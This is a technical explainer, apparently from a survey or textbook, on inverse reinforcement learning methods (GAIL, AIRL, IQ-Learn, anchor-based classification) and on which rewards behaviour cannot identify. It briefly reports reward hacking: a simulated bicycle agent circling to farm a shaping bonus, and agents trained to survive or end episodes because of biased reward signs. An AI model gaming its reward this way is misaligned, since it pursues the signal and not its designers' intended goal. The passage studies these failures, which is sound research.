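Adding the log of the policy's known probability, q, to the classifier's log-odds preserves the cyclist's preference for the park route even when the policy matches the cyclist's behaviour. The cyclist takes the park route 80 per cent of the time. Suppose the policy still takes it 50 per cent of the time. The best classifier outputs 0.8/1.3, or 0.62, for the park and 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, for the other route, so its log-odds are 0.47 and −0.92. Adding log q, which is −0.69 for both routes, gives rewards that differ by 1.386, the same weight that maximum likelihood found. If the policy improves and also takes the park 80 per cent of the time, the classifier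 outputs 0.5 for both routes and the log-odds are zero. But log q is now log 0.8 for the park and log 0.2 for the other route, so the rewards still differ by 1.386.

If the policy's probabilities are available, one could skip adversarial training and fit the policy directly to the demonstrated actions by maximum likelihood. Finn and colleagues argue against this when the policy is too simple to represent everything the demonstrator does. Maximum likelihood severely penalises a model for giving a demonstrated action a low probability, so a limited model spreads its probability over all the demonstrations and whatever lies between them. If a driver passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the fitted policy could drive into it. A limited policy trained adversarially tends to pass on only one side.

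### Imitation without a reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reached a similar game from the opposite direction. They pointed out that many researchers evaluate a learned reward only by the policy it produces, and asked what policy results from running inverse reinforcement learning and then ordinary reinforcement learning on the learned reward. If that policy can be described directly, recovering the reward first is unnecessary.

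They begin with a general version of the fitting problem, in which the reward can be any function of state and action and a convex penalty ψ(r) discourages extreme ones:

maximise over r: E_D[r] − max_π {E_π[r] + H(π)} − ψ(r).

E_D[r] is the expected discounted reward of the demonstrations, and H(π) is the causal entropy. The next step is to describe each policy by its occupancy measure ρ_π(s,a), the discounted number of visits to each state-action pair. Nothing is lost in doing so, because dividing ρ_π(s,a) by the total for state s recovers the policy. The expected reward becomes Σ ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a), which is linear in ρ_π, and the entropy is concave in it. The problem is now convex on the policy's side and concave on the reward's side. For such problems the order of the two optimisations doesn't affect the answer, so we can put the policy on the outside:

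minimise over π: max_r {Σ_s,a (ρ_D(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)) r(s,a) − ψ(r)} − H(π).

The expression with max_r is the convex conjugate of the penalty, written ψ*(ρ_D − ρ_π). It measures how far the policy's visits are from the demonstrator's. Inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning therefore finds the highest-entropy policy among those that visit roughly the same states and actions as the demonstrator, and the penalty on the reward determines how that closeness is measured.

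With no penalty on the reward, any mismatch lets the reward grow without limit, so the learner must visit each state-action pair exactly as often as the demonstrator does. This is feature matching with one feature for every state-action pair. It is useless with limited data because it forbids every pair missing from the demonstrations. If the penalty allows only rewards w·φ(s,a) with weights of length at most 1, the conjugate is the distance between the two vectors of feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. That works in large environments but can't reproduce behaviour that the features fail to describe.

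Ho and Ermon chose a penalty between these extremes. Written for rewards instead of their costs, it is

ψ(r) = E_D[r − log(1 − e^−r)] for positive rewards,

and infinite otherwise. Substituting C = 1 − e^−r, which lies between 0 and 1, turns the expression inside the maximum into

E_D[log C(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − C(s,a))].

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier C to estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator. When the classifier is optimal, its training objective equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures of the demonstrator and the learned policy. This divergence is zero only when the two measures are the same. GAIL alternates between a gradient step that improves the classifier and a policy step of limited size that uses −log(1 − C) as the reward.

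GAIL was a large advance in imitation. On nine simulated control tasks, it almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while supervised learning on the expert's actions never exceeded 60 per cent. Supervised learning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with an arm. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the environment as was used to train the expert from the true reward.

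Once the policy matches the demonstrator, however, the classifier contains almost no information about the demonstrator's reward. Its best output is 1/2 for every state-action pair, so the reward is a constant −log(1/2), or 0.69, which fits any behaviour. In the park example, while the policy still chooses each route half the time, the GAIL reward is 0.96 for the park and 0.34 for the other route, which pushes the policy towards the park. The difference vanishes as the policy's probability of choosing the park approaches the demonstrator's 80 per cent, because these rewards reflect only how the current policy differs from the demonstrator's.

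With an entropy bonus of weight λ, the policy stops just short of a perfect match, and the two rewards differ by about λ × 1.386 when the policy chooses the preferred action close to 80 per cent of the time. The preference is still there in principle, but Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task except the reaching arm. There they used 0.001, which would give a difference of about 0.0014, and that would be very hard to detect in a trained network. Finn and colleagues conclude that the reward in GAIL remains implicit in the discriminator and cannot be recovered.

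### What an unrestricted discriminator learns

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted GAIL's performance and a reward as well. They first implemented the classifier of whole trajectories described above, which had existed only as theory, and found that it overfitted and gave the policy a poor learning signal. On a simulated four-legged "ant" it scored 461, against 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert. So they applied the same form to single steps:

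C(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)).

As before, the policy's reward is the log-odds, f(s,a) − log π(a|s), so the policy maximises the total of f plus entropy. When the policy matches the demonstrator, the best output is again 1/2, but this time it tells us something. An output of 1/2 requires exp(f(s,a)) = π(a|s), and therefore

f(s,a) = log π_D(a|s) = A(s,a),

where π_D is the demonstrator's policy and A is the advantage under the demonstrator's true reward. For the cyclist at the junction, f converges to −0.31 for the lane and −1.31 for the road.

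The advantage, log π_D(a|s), is a valid answer to the inverse problem, because a soft-optimal agent with this reward behaves exactly like the demonstrator. Unfortunately, the agent also follows the demonstrator's policy in every other environment, because the optimal policy for this reward doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. If we assume that every state has a soft value of zero, the soft Bellman equations give V(s) = log Σ_a π_D(a|s) = log 1 = 0, which confirms the assumption for any transition probabilities.

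Suppose roadworks block the lane halfway, so that it now leads back to the junction. A cyclist with the original reward would enter the lane only 21 per cent of the time and otherwise take the road. An agent trained on f would still enter the lane 73 per cent of the time and ride back to the junction, over and over. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics, because it scores an action by where the action used to lead.

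### Separating the reward from the shaping

In a deterministic environment, and if the true reward r(s) depends only on the state, the advantage has a simple structure:

A(s,a) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

It is the true reward plus a potential-shaping term, with the soft value as the potential. Fu and colleagues gave the discriminator the same structure:

f(s,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses two neural networks, g and h. The network h is meant to capture the shaping, which is specific to one environment, leaving the reward in g.

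At the optimum f equals the advantage, and one way to achieve this is for g to equal r and h to equal V. To see whether there are others, set the two expressions equal and move everything about the current state to the left:

[g(s) − h(s)] − [r(s) − V(s)] = γ[V(s') − h(s')].

The left side is the same for every action, so the right side must be too. The error V − h must therefore have the same value in any two states that can both follow s. Two such states are linked. If chains of links connect all the states, the error is the same everywhere, so g(s) = r(s) + constant. Fu and colleagues call an environment decomposable if its states are all connected in this way.

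The recovery theorem needs all of the following:

- The demonstrator is soft-optimal, and the true reward depends only on the state.
- The transitions are deterministic and decomposable, and γ is above zero.
- Training reaches the global optimum, which requires the policy to match the demonstrator exactly.

Decomposability is easy to violate. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a grid on which every move leads to an adjacent cell. If we colour the cells like a chessboard, every move changes colour, so no white cell is linked to a black one. With γ below 1, g can then add any amount to every white cell and a different amount to every black cell, because h can compensate. This doesn't affect behaviour in the training grid, where the agent has to alternate between colours. In a new version that allows the agent to stay put, the added amounts might make it stay on a white cell when the demonstrator's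 reward gives it no reason to. Including a "stay" action in the training grid links the colours and prevents this. Fu and colleagues state that the environments in their experiments satisfy the condition, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks do.

Fu and colleagues also prove a converse, that only a reward depending on the state alone can be guaranteed to produce the right behaviour under all possible dynamics. That guarantee therefore requires restricting g to states, but the restriction rules out many ordinary preferences. A cyclist who dislikes pedalling hard, for example, has a reward that depends on the action. A state-only g must either represent this dislike as a preference for places where the cyclist happens to pedal gently or omit it. The restriction also made imitation worse on a running robot called Half-Cheetah. The expert scored 1,811, while AIRL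 scored 1,840 with a reward over states and actions and 892 with a reward over states alone.

*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tried to keep the reward dependent on both state and action, using a separate potential function for shaping. That potential is based on empowerment, which measures how much influence an agent has over what happens next. Training the potential with its own objective gives it less freedom than h has in AIRL, but it also ties the shaping to empowerment, which need not equal the demonstrator's soft value.

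### The maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment and then training a new policy on it in another. They first used random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions, where acting in one state earned a reward of 1. With a state-only reward, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and the policy trained on it under new transition probabilities was optimal. With a reward over states and actions, AIRL recovered the advantage, and the new policy was barely better than random.

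In the second test, a point moves through a small maze to a target. During training, a wall forces it to go around on the left, and at test time the opening is on the right. GAIL's learned policy scored −29.9 in the changed maze, and the trajectory classifier scored −40.2 with actions in its reward and −41.8 without. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the target consistently. The rewards that included actions encouraged the agent to take the old path, which was now blocked.

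In the third test, the researchers changed the agent's body. They trained the ant to run forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. The ant then had to turn to face the direction of travel and crawl with its hind legs.

| Method | Score with two legs disabled |
|---|---|
| Policy learned by GAIL | −58.8 |
| Trajectory classifier, reward over states and actions | −44.8 |
| Trajectory classifier, reward over states only | −43.4 |
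| AIRL, reward over states only | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |

AIRL was the only method that moved the ant forwards, which is strong evidence that its reward described the goal and not the old gait. But its score was only 41 per cent of what the same training achieved with the true reward. These scores are averages of five runs from 2017, and every demonstrator was a policy that the researchers had trained on a known reward. The tests show that the separation can work when the demonstrator nearly fits the model, but they provide little evidence about human demonstrators.

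### Removing the game

Adversarial training is hard to manage. The policy changes while the discriminator is learning from it, and small details of the implementation can decide whether the two settle down. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the second player. Their method, inverse soft Q-learning, relies on the fact that a table or network of soft Q-values determines both the policy and the reward. The policy is the usual softmax, and solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward gives

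r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s').

The observer can therefore replace the reward in Ho and Ermon's problem with this expression and search over Q alone. No inner search for the best policy is necessary, because the softmax already gives it. The objective becomes

E_D[r(s,a)] − E[V(s_0)] − ψ(r),

which is the reward of the demonstrations minus the soft value of the starting state s_0, with a penalty on the reward. Apart from the penalty, this is the maximum likelihood objective again. For the penalties that Garg and colleagues consider, it is concave in Q, so it has a single peak.

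A further step shows where the reward comes from. Along the demonstrations, the discounted total of V(s) − γV(s') telescopes to the value of the first state. Using this to rewrite the second term leaves

E_D[Q(s,a) − V(s)] − ψ(r) = E_D[log π(a|s)] − ψ(r).

The first term is now the log-probability of the demonstrated actions, the quantity supervised copying maximises. Adding any amount b(s) to all the Q-values in a state changes the reward but not this term. The data therefore determine the policy, and the penalty determines which of the rewards consistent with that policy we recover. In the park example, where each route leads straight home, the demonstrations determine only the difference between the two rewards, which is 1.386. A weak penalty on the squared reward, averaged over the demonstrations, then gives 0.28 for the park and −1.11 for the other route, and a different penalty would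 give a different pair.

IQ-Learn imitated experts far better than its predecessors did. With one demonstration of the simulated humanoid, it scored 5,227, against 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, its learned rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones in the environment where it was trained. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that these rewards depend on the dynamics and so do not transfer directly, which is the limitation AIRL was designed to overcome. Removing the adversarial game makes the fitting more stable but adds no information about the reward.

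### When the episode ends

Agents can also score well on these benchmarks for reasons unrelated to the demonstrations. Many simulated tasks end as soon as the robot falls over. Most implementations treat such an episode as shorter, which amounts to giving the agent zero reward from then on. Gleave and Toyer point out that some network designs force the learned reward to be always positive or always negative until the episode ends, so its sign alone is enough to train the agent to survive or to end the episode quickly.

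GAIL's reward of −log(1 − C) is always positive. A discriminator that has learned nothing and outputs 1/2 everywhere gives a reward of 0.69 per step, so without discounting, a robot that stays up for 1,000 steps gets ten times as much reward as one that falls after 100. On a task that mostly requires staying upright, the result looks like successful imitation. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding by Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues that a fixed positive reward per step produces seemingly competent behaviour on Hopper. On a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, the same bias discourages success, because the agent gets the most reward by never reaching the goal.

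AIRL's recovery theorem guarantees the reward only up to a constant, which can also bias the agent toward longer or shorter episodes. Adding a constant to the reward in every state is harmless if it also applies to the state after the episode ends, but AIRL's training data omit that state, so the method can't learn a reward for it. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on fixed-length tasks, where the problem doesn't arise.

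Gleave and Toyer question how closely AIRL follows the maximum entropy likelihood. Its discriminator has the same gradient as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning if the environment is deterministic, there is no discounting, and f is already the advantage for the current reward. Nothing guarantees the last condition at any point during training, and researchers routinely use AIRL with discounting. Gleave and Toyer see the result as intuition for why AIRL often works, not as proof that it converges.

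Random transitions cause a deeper problem because AIRL's f depends only on the current and next states, while the advantage also depends on the action. Suppose a careful rider arrives home dry nine times in ten and a careless one five times in ten. Whenever they arrive dry, the current and next states are the same for both riders, so f must give both the same score, even though careful and careless riding have different advantages. Fu and colleagues treat f as a noisy estimate of the advantage in such cases, but the recovery theorem doesn't apply.

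### Classification first, reward second

Gleave and Toyer suggested in 2022 that a model-free method derived directly from maximum causal entropy would probably be more stable than these approximations. Recent work has moved toward such methods, often by borrowing from economics. In their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust call it a promising direction to combine reinforcement learning's value updates with the two-step estimators of econometrics.

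*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from log π_D(a|s), the reward that AIRL was designed to avoid. This is always a valid reward, so the observer first estimates the demonstrator's policy, which is an ordinary classification problem. Every other reward that explains the same policy differs from log π_D(a|s) by potential shaping, so the observer needs an extra assumption to choose among them. The simplest is that one action in each state, the anchor, has a known reward. The other rewards then follow from the value of always taking the anchor action, which regression can estimate from recorded transitions by solving a linear equation.

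In the cyclist example, suppose the observer knows the rewards along the lane, which are 0 for entering it and 10 for riding on to reach home. Entering the lane is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The log-probability of taking the road is 1 lower than that of taking the lane, so the road is worth 8, and since it leads straight home, its reward is also 8. This correctly recovers the action's reward of 10 points for arriving minus 2 for traffic. The method works without a state-only reward, deterministic transitions or a game, but the anchor must be correct. If the observer wrongly believed that reaching home by the lane earned 5 points, they would conclude that the road was worth 3.5.

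The paper allows other assumptions in place of a fixed anchor, such as a known average reward in each state. Its error bounds separate errors in the estimated policy from errors in the values. In its experiments, the method recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier neural-network method that relies on a single anchor action, and remained stable when the anchor was rare or there were many actions. Either GAIL or AIRL can supply the policy estimate that the method uses.

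The same paper proves that an observer who only wants to compare policies in the original environment can skip the second stage. Potential shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy that starts from a given state, so differences between policies are the same under log π_D as under the true reward. Under log π_D, always taking the lane is worth −0.31 and always taking the road is worth −1.31. The difference is one point, as it is between their true values of 9 and 8. AIRL's unrestricted discriminator therefore learns a reward that can be used to compare policies, but the reward fails when the transition probabilities or the discount factor change.

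GLADIUS, which Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain introduced in 2025, also uses an anchor, but it searches for Q-values that simultaneously make the recorded choices probable and satisfy the soft Bellman equation for the anchor actions. Each record contains only one of the possible next states, so a squared error in the equation counts the environment's randomness as a mistake in the values. GLADIUS trains a second function to estimate and remove this excess. It works from a fixed dataset without estimating the transition probabilities, and Kang and colleagues prove that the search reaches the global optimum under their conditions.

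All of these methods have trouble with actions that the demonstrator never took. The theory behind the classification approach assumes that every action has a positive probability and that the data cover the states those actions lead to. If a cyclist has never used the river path, log π_D for that path could be −5 or −50, and the fitted value depends on how the network extrapolates. In an adversarial method, the policy takes the river path during training, and training the discriminator lowers f because the demonstrations contain no such rides. The path then gets a low reward whether the cyclist dislikes it or has never heard of it.

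## Which rewards the same behaviour cannot tell apart

An observer may learn about untried actions by watching for longer. Suppose they have watched long enough to know the demonstrator's policy π exactly. Suppose also that they know the transition probabilities, the discount factor γ and the temperature λ, and that the demonstrator is soft-optimal. A reward is identifiable if this knowledge determines it. In general it doesn't, and how much this matters depends on what the observer wants to use the reward for.

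### One free number for each state

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards remain. Take a policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and let v be any function of the state. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) v(s')

has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value.

We can check this by substituting the reward into the soft Bellman equations and trying v as the solution. The last term of the reward cancels the expected value of the next state, leaving Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The log-sum-exp of these Q-values is v(s) + λ log Σ_a π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one. So v solves the equations, and the policy exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ) is π.

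No other function solves the equations. Suppose V also solves them, and let m be the largest amount by which V exceeds v in any state. The equations make the gap in each state a kind of average of γ times the gaps in the states that can follow, so m is at most γm. Since γ is below 1, m can't be positive. The same reasoning, applied to the state where V is furthest below v, shows that V can't be lower either, so V and v are equal.

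The formula above gives every reward for which π is the soft-optimal policy. Any such reward has some soft value V, and solving the soft Bellman equations for the reward gives the formula with v = V.

With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the action probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state, and an unknown temperature usually adds one more. We can infer from behaviour how much better one action is than another in total, but not how much of that difference comes from immediate reward and how much from later value. Cao and colleagues regard separating the two as the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning.

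The simplest choice is v = 0, which leaves r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s), the reward that AIRL's unrestricted discriminator learned. Under this reward every state has the same value, so the agent has no reason to look ahead. Cao and colleagues call such a demonstrator myopic. Any behaviour, however far-sighted it looks, could therefore come from an agent that values each action for its own sake. For example, if a chess player sacrifices a queen and wins six moves later, the reward could be for sacrificing the queen in positions like that one rather than for winning.

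*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) considers an observer who allows only rewards of the form λ log p, one for each candidate policy p. It proves that fitting such a reward with the maximum causal entropy objective is equivalent to imitation, in which the policy is fitted directly to the demonstrated actions by maximum likelihood. The equivalence holds for both finite and unlimited data. Inverse reinforcement learning can therefore add something to imitation only if the observer restricts the rewards in some other way.

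### Potential shaping

The terms in v come from an older problem in reinforcement learning. Designers often add small extra rewards to guide an agent during training, and the agent may then pursue these instead of the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 agent that rode a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned the bonus on part of every lap.

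The remedy is to subtract the bonus when the agent retreats. This can be done by giving each state a potential Φ(s) and adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. In an undiscounted example from Klassen, each step has a reward of −1, and a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then total 1, so repeating them forever earns more than reaching a goal worth 100. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the step back loses an extra 3, and the two steps total −2, as they did without the bonus.

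With a discount factor below 1, the additions along an endless trajectory telescope to −Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the starting state. This changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this holds in every environment. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, can make the wrong policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

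Potential shaping does not change soft-optimal behaviour either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that shaping lowers the soft Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), which cancels in the softmax. In Cao and colleagues' formula the potential is −v, so when rewards depend only on the state and the action, shaping accounts for all the ambiguity about the reward that remains after observing a soft-optimal demonstrator in a known environment.

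### Two rooms and two buttons

An agent moves between two rooms, A and B. In either room, the right button leads to B and the left button leads to A. The observer sees the agent press right 80 per cent of the time in both rooms. Let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1.

One possible reward, the button reward, gives the agent ln 4, or about 1.39, for pressing the right button and zero for everything else. The two rooms are then equally valuable, so only the immediate reward matters, and the agent presses right with odds of 4 to 1.

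Perhaps the agent instead likes room B. Under a "room reward", each step begun in B earns 2 ln 4, or 2.77, whichever button the agent presses, and steps begun in A earn nothing. Room B is then worth 2.77 more than room A. The agent gets there one step after pressing right, so discounting halves the difference to 1.39, and the odds of pressing right are again 4 to 1.

| | Log-policy reward | Button reward | Room reward |
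|---|---|---|---|
| Press right in A | −0.22 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Press left in A | −1.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Press right in B | −0.22 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| Press left in B | −1.61 | 0 | 2.77 |
| Soft value of A | 0 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Soft value of B | 0 | 3.22 | 5.99 |

If an electrician swaps the wires so that right leads to A and left leads to B, an agent with the button reward still presses right 80 per cent of the time, while an agent with the room reward presses left 80 per cent of the time. The two agents behaved identically in every room before the swap, so watching them then could not have distinguished them. An observer who inferred the wrong reward would have imitated the agent perfectly before the swap, but would predict the wrong button as the more likely choice after it.

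Many other rewards fit as well. If being in B earns d and pressing right earns ln 4 − d/2, the agent presses right 80 per cent of the time in the original rooms, whatever d is. After the swap, its odds of pressing right are 4e^−d to 1. These are even at d = ln 4, and varying d can give any probability strictly between 0 and 1. The original behaviour therefore doesn't constrain how often the agent will press right in the rewired rooms. Observing it there would distinguish an agent rewarded for pressing right from one rewarded for being in B.

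The consequences are worse for someone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Suppose the agent has the room reward, but a machine that has learned the button reward operates the rewired buttons for it. The best policy for the button reward is always to press right. This is the worst possible policy under the room reward, because it keeps the agent in A forever or takes it out of B at the first opportunity.

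Changing the discount factor also distinguishes the rewards. If γ rose to 0.9 in the original rooms, so that the agent cared more about the future, it would still press right 80 per cent of the time under the button reward, but 92 per cent of the time under the room reward.

This is consistent with the proof that shaping is safe in every environment, even though the button and room rewards differ only by shaping. The proof assumes that the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. The button reward becomes the room reward when we add shaping with a potential of 0 in A and −2.77 in B. Pressing right in A leads to B, so shaping lowers its reward by 1.39. After the swap, pressing right in A leads to A, so the shaping term should be zero, but a reward recorded for each state and action still contains the old −1.39. To correct this, the observer would have to know which part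 of the recovered reward is shaping. AIRL's second network was an attempt to keep that part separate.

### Rewards for outcomes

Cao and colleagues let the reward depend on the state and the action. Skalse and colleagues also let it depend on the next state, which allows more rewards to fit the same behaviour. Suppose a cyclist riding home arrives dry half the time and wet half the time, and the ride earns 1 point on average. The cyclist might get 2 points for arriving dry and none for arriving wet, or the reverse. Only the average affects the choice of route, so the observer can't tell whether the cyclist prefers to arrive dry or wet.

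If the weather changes, the average changes too, by an amount that the old behaviour doesn't limit. Suppose the ride now ends dry 60 per cent of the time. A reward of 496 for arriving dry and −494 for arriving wet has an average of 1 in the old weather and 100 in the new. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old, however slightly, then for any average one chooses, some reward that fits the old behaviour gives the action that average. This is because the old and new probabilities put two different conditions on the same list of outcome rewards, and two such conditions always have a common solution.

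Small changes cause large errors only when the rewards are enormous, so an observer who can put a sensible limit on the size of the reward also limits this problem. The problem disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, but transfer can still fail, as in the example of the two rooms.

### A perfect demonstrator reveals less

Even more rewards are consistent with the behaviour of an agent that never makes a mistake. In the original two rooms, let b be the reward for pressing right and d the reward for being in B. If a soft-optimal agent presses right 80 per cent of the time, then b + d/2 = ln 4, which is a line in the plane of possible rewards. An exactly optimal agent that always presses right tells us only that b + d/2 > 0, which is half of the plane.

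In the general case, Skalse and colleagues show that a compatible reward can be built by choosing any value for each state, giving the chosen action exactly the reward that produces this value, and giving each rejected action any reward smaller than the one that would produce it. There is still one free number for each state, plus one for each rejected action, limited only by an inequality. Even this assumes that the demonstrator uses all the optimal actions when several are tied. Otherwise a rejected action might be as good as the chosen one, and a reward of zero for everything would again be a candidate.

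Mistakes are therefore informative, but only when their frequency depends on how much reward they lose. An agent that presses a random button one time in ten, however much reward is at stake, reveals no more than a perfect one. Ramachandran and Amir's noisily optimal demonstrator errs less often when a mistake loses more reward, and Skalse and colleagues prove that it leaves the reward ambiguous in exactly the same ways as the soft-optimal one. An observer still has to know which of these two models is right, because fitting the wrong one can produce a reward outside the correct family, like the hidden penalty on the branch with three worthless options.

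Perfect demonstrators also avoid states they have no reason to visit, so their behaviour reveals little about the rewards there. If the main road that the lane-taking cyclist avoids were longer, a prize of a million points could lie halfway along it, provided that turning into the road carried a large enough penalty to keep the cyclist away. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in unvisited states can be almost anything, as long as the steps leading into them compensate. If the city then opened a side street that joined the road at its midpoint, the observer would have no basis for predicting whether the cyclist would use it.

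A soft-optimal demonstrator eventually tries every action, so unlimited data cover every state that some sequence of actions can reach. But with limited data, some actions may never appear. If a cyclist passes a turning 1,000 times without taking it, the observer can be fairly confident that the probability of taking it is below 0.3 per cent, which puts its advantage below −5.8λ. The soft-optimal model then gives only an upper bound on that action's advantage, as exact optimality does.

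### When the ambiguity matters

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on the question we use the reward to answer. Skalse and colleagues treat both the data (such as a policy) and the answer (such as the best route home) as functions of the reward. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same answer. This test applies to a type of data rather than to an algorithm, so if a question fails it, a better algorithm won't help.

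A demonstrator's behaviour reveals enough about the reward to find the best policy in the original environment, whether the demonstrator is exactly optimal, noisily optimal or soft-optimal. A method can therefore succeed at apprenticeship learning while recovering the wrong reward, so good performance in the training environment is weak evidence that the reward is right.

Ranking the other policies in the same environment is harder, but it matters because reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy, and the reward must then distinguish better policies from worse ones. A soft-optimal demonstrator's behaviour determines the whole ranking, while an exactly optimal demonstrator's usually doesn't. If a cyclist with three routes home always takes the lane, an observer knows that the lane is best but not whether the main road is better than the towpath. *Partial Identifiability and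 Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that every environment with more than one state or more than two actions has some pair of rewards that produce the same optimal behaviour but rank the other policies differently.

Economists care most about using recovered rewards to predict how people will respond to a change. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world. The tax had varied little, so past data gave little evidence of how people would behave under a lower one. Economists estimated drivers' preferences and simulated other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

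Some predictions like this are the same under both rewards. Suppose that a tax takes 1 point from the agent each time it presses the right button, and the wiring stays the same. After we subtract the tax from both the button and room rewards, they still differ by the same shaping, so they still predict the same behaviour, with the agent pressing right 60 per cent of the time. Under both rewards, the tax also lowers the agent's soft value by 1.41 in either room. An observer who knows the size of a tax in units of reward can therefore predict its effect without knowing which of the fitting rewards is true, provided that the tax changes only the rewards for actions.

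A change in where actions lead fails the test, as the rewired rooms showed. A reform that altered how quickly cars wear out would be such a change. A new discount factor also fails. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for all three kinds of demonstrator, a reward that fits under one discount factor may have the wrong optimal policies under another. The only exception is an environment where the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

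Behaviour also can't show which state the agent is better off in, however long we observe it, because v can be any function of the state. With the button reward, the agent is equally well off in both rooms. With the room reward, it is 2.77 points better off in B, and other rewards that fit the behaviour equally well make it better off in A.

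## Assumptions and data that narrow the reward down

A soft-optimal demonstrator's policy leaves one number undetermined for each state, the soft value v(s). An observer can determine these values by watching the demonstrator under other conditions or by assuming something about the reward. Watching under other conditions can also reveal mistakes in the observer's model, which an assumption about the reward often can't do because a false assumption may still fit the original behaviour perfectly.

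### A second discount factor or a second environment

Observing the button-pressing agent at a second discount factor separates the two explanations of its behaviour. At γ = 0.5, it presses right 80 per cent of the time under either reward. At γ = 0.25, it still does so under the button reward, but only 67 per cent of the time under the room reward, because discounting reduces the 2.77 points for being in room B to 0.69. More generally, if pressing right earns b and being in B earns d, the behaviour at γ = 0.5 shows that b + 0.5d = 1.39, and the behaviour at γ = 0.25 gives the value of b + 0.25d. These two equations determine b and d.

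Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two demonstrators who share a reward but differ in their discount factors, their environments or both. Their formula expresses the reward in terms of either policy, and the two expressions must agree:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s' P₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s') = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s' P₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s').

With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations in 2n unknown soft values. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn the condition for solving them into a test that a computer can run. The coefficients form a matrix with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each unknown. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning it has 2n − 1 linearly independent rows. A rank of 2n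 is impossible, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. The two rooms pass the test because their four-by-four matrix has rank 3.

If only the discount factor changes, the test simplifies to requiring that constants be the only functions of the state whose expected next value is the same under every action.

The equations may also have no solution, so the assumption of a shared reward can be tested. In the two rooms, each button leads to the same place from either room, so a new discount factor must shift the log-odds of pressing right by the same amount in both. If the agent changed its behaviour only in room A, no single reward could explain both policies, and the observer would know that the reward had changed or that the agent was not soft-optimal.

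Passing the rank test doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. Suppose the agent likes room B and the observer records 1,000 presses at each discount factor. With factors of 0.5 and 0.25, the estimate of d has a standard error of about 0.4, against a true value of 2.77. With factors of 0.5 and 0.49, the standard error is about 11, because the observer divides a small difference in behaviour by 0.01. This is why Cao and colleagues say the equations need to be well conditioned. Swapping the wires works better than changing the discount factor. It turns b + 0.5d into b − 0.5d, which gives a standard error of 0.11 with the same amount of data.

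When the demonstrators are people, a change of environment is also more plausible than a change of discount factor. An observer who uses two discount factors has to know both, and van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known because choices don't reveal it without further assumptions. Groups that discount differently, such as students and pensioners, probably want different things as well. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one demonstrator through a changing environment instead. For example, an observer could follow a commuter before and after a bridge closes, provided that the closure doesn't change what the commuter wants and that the commuter has had time to learn the new travel times.

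### What no number of demonstrators can reveal

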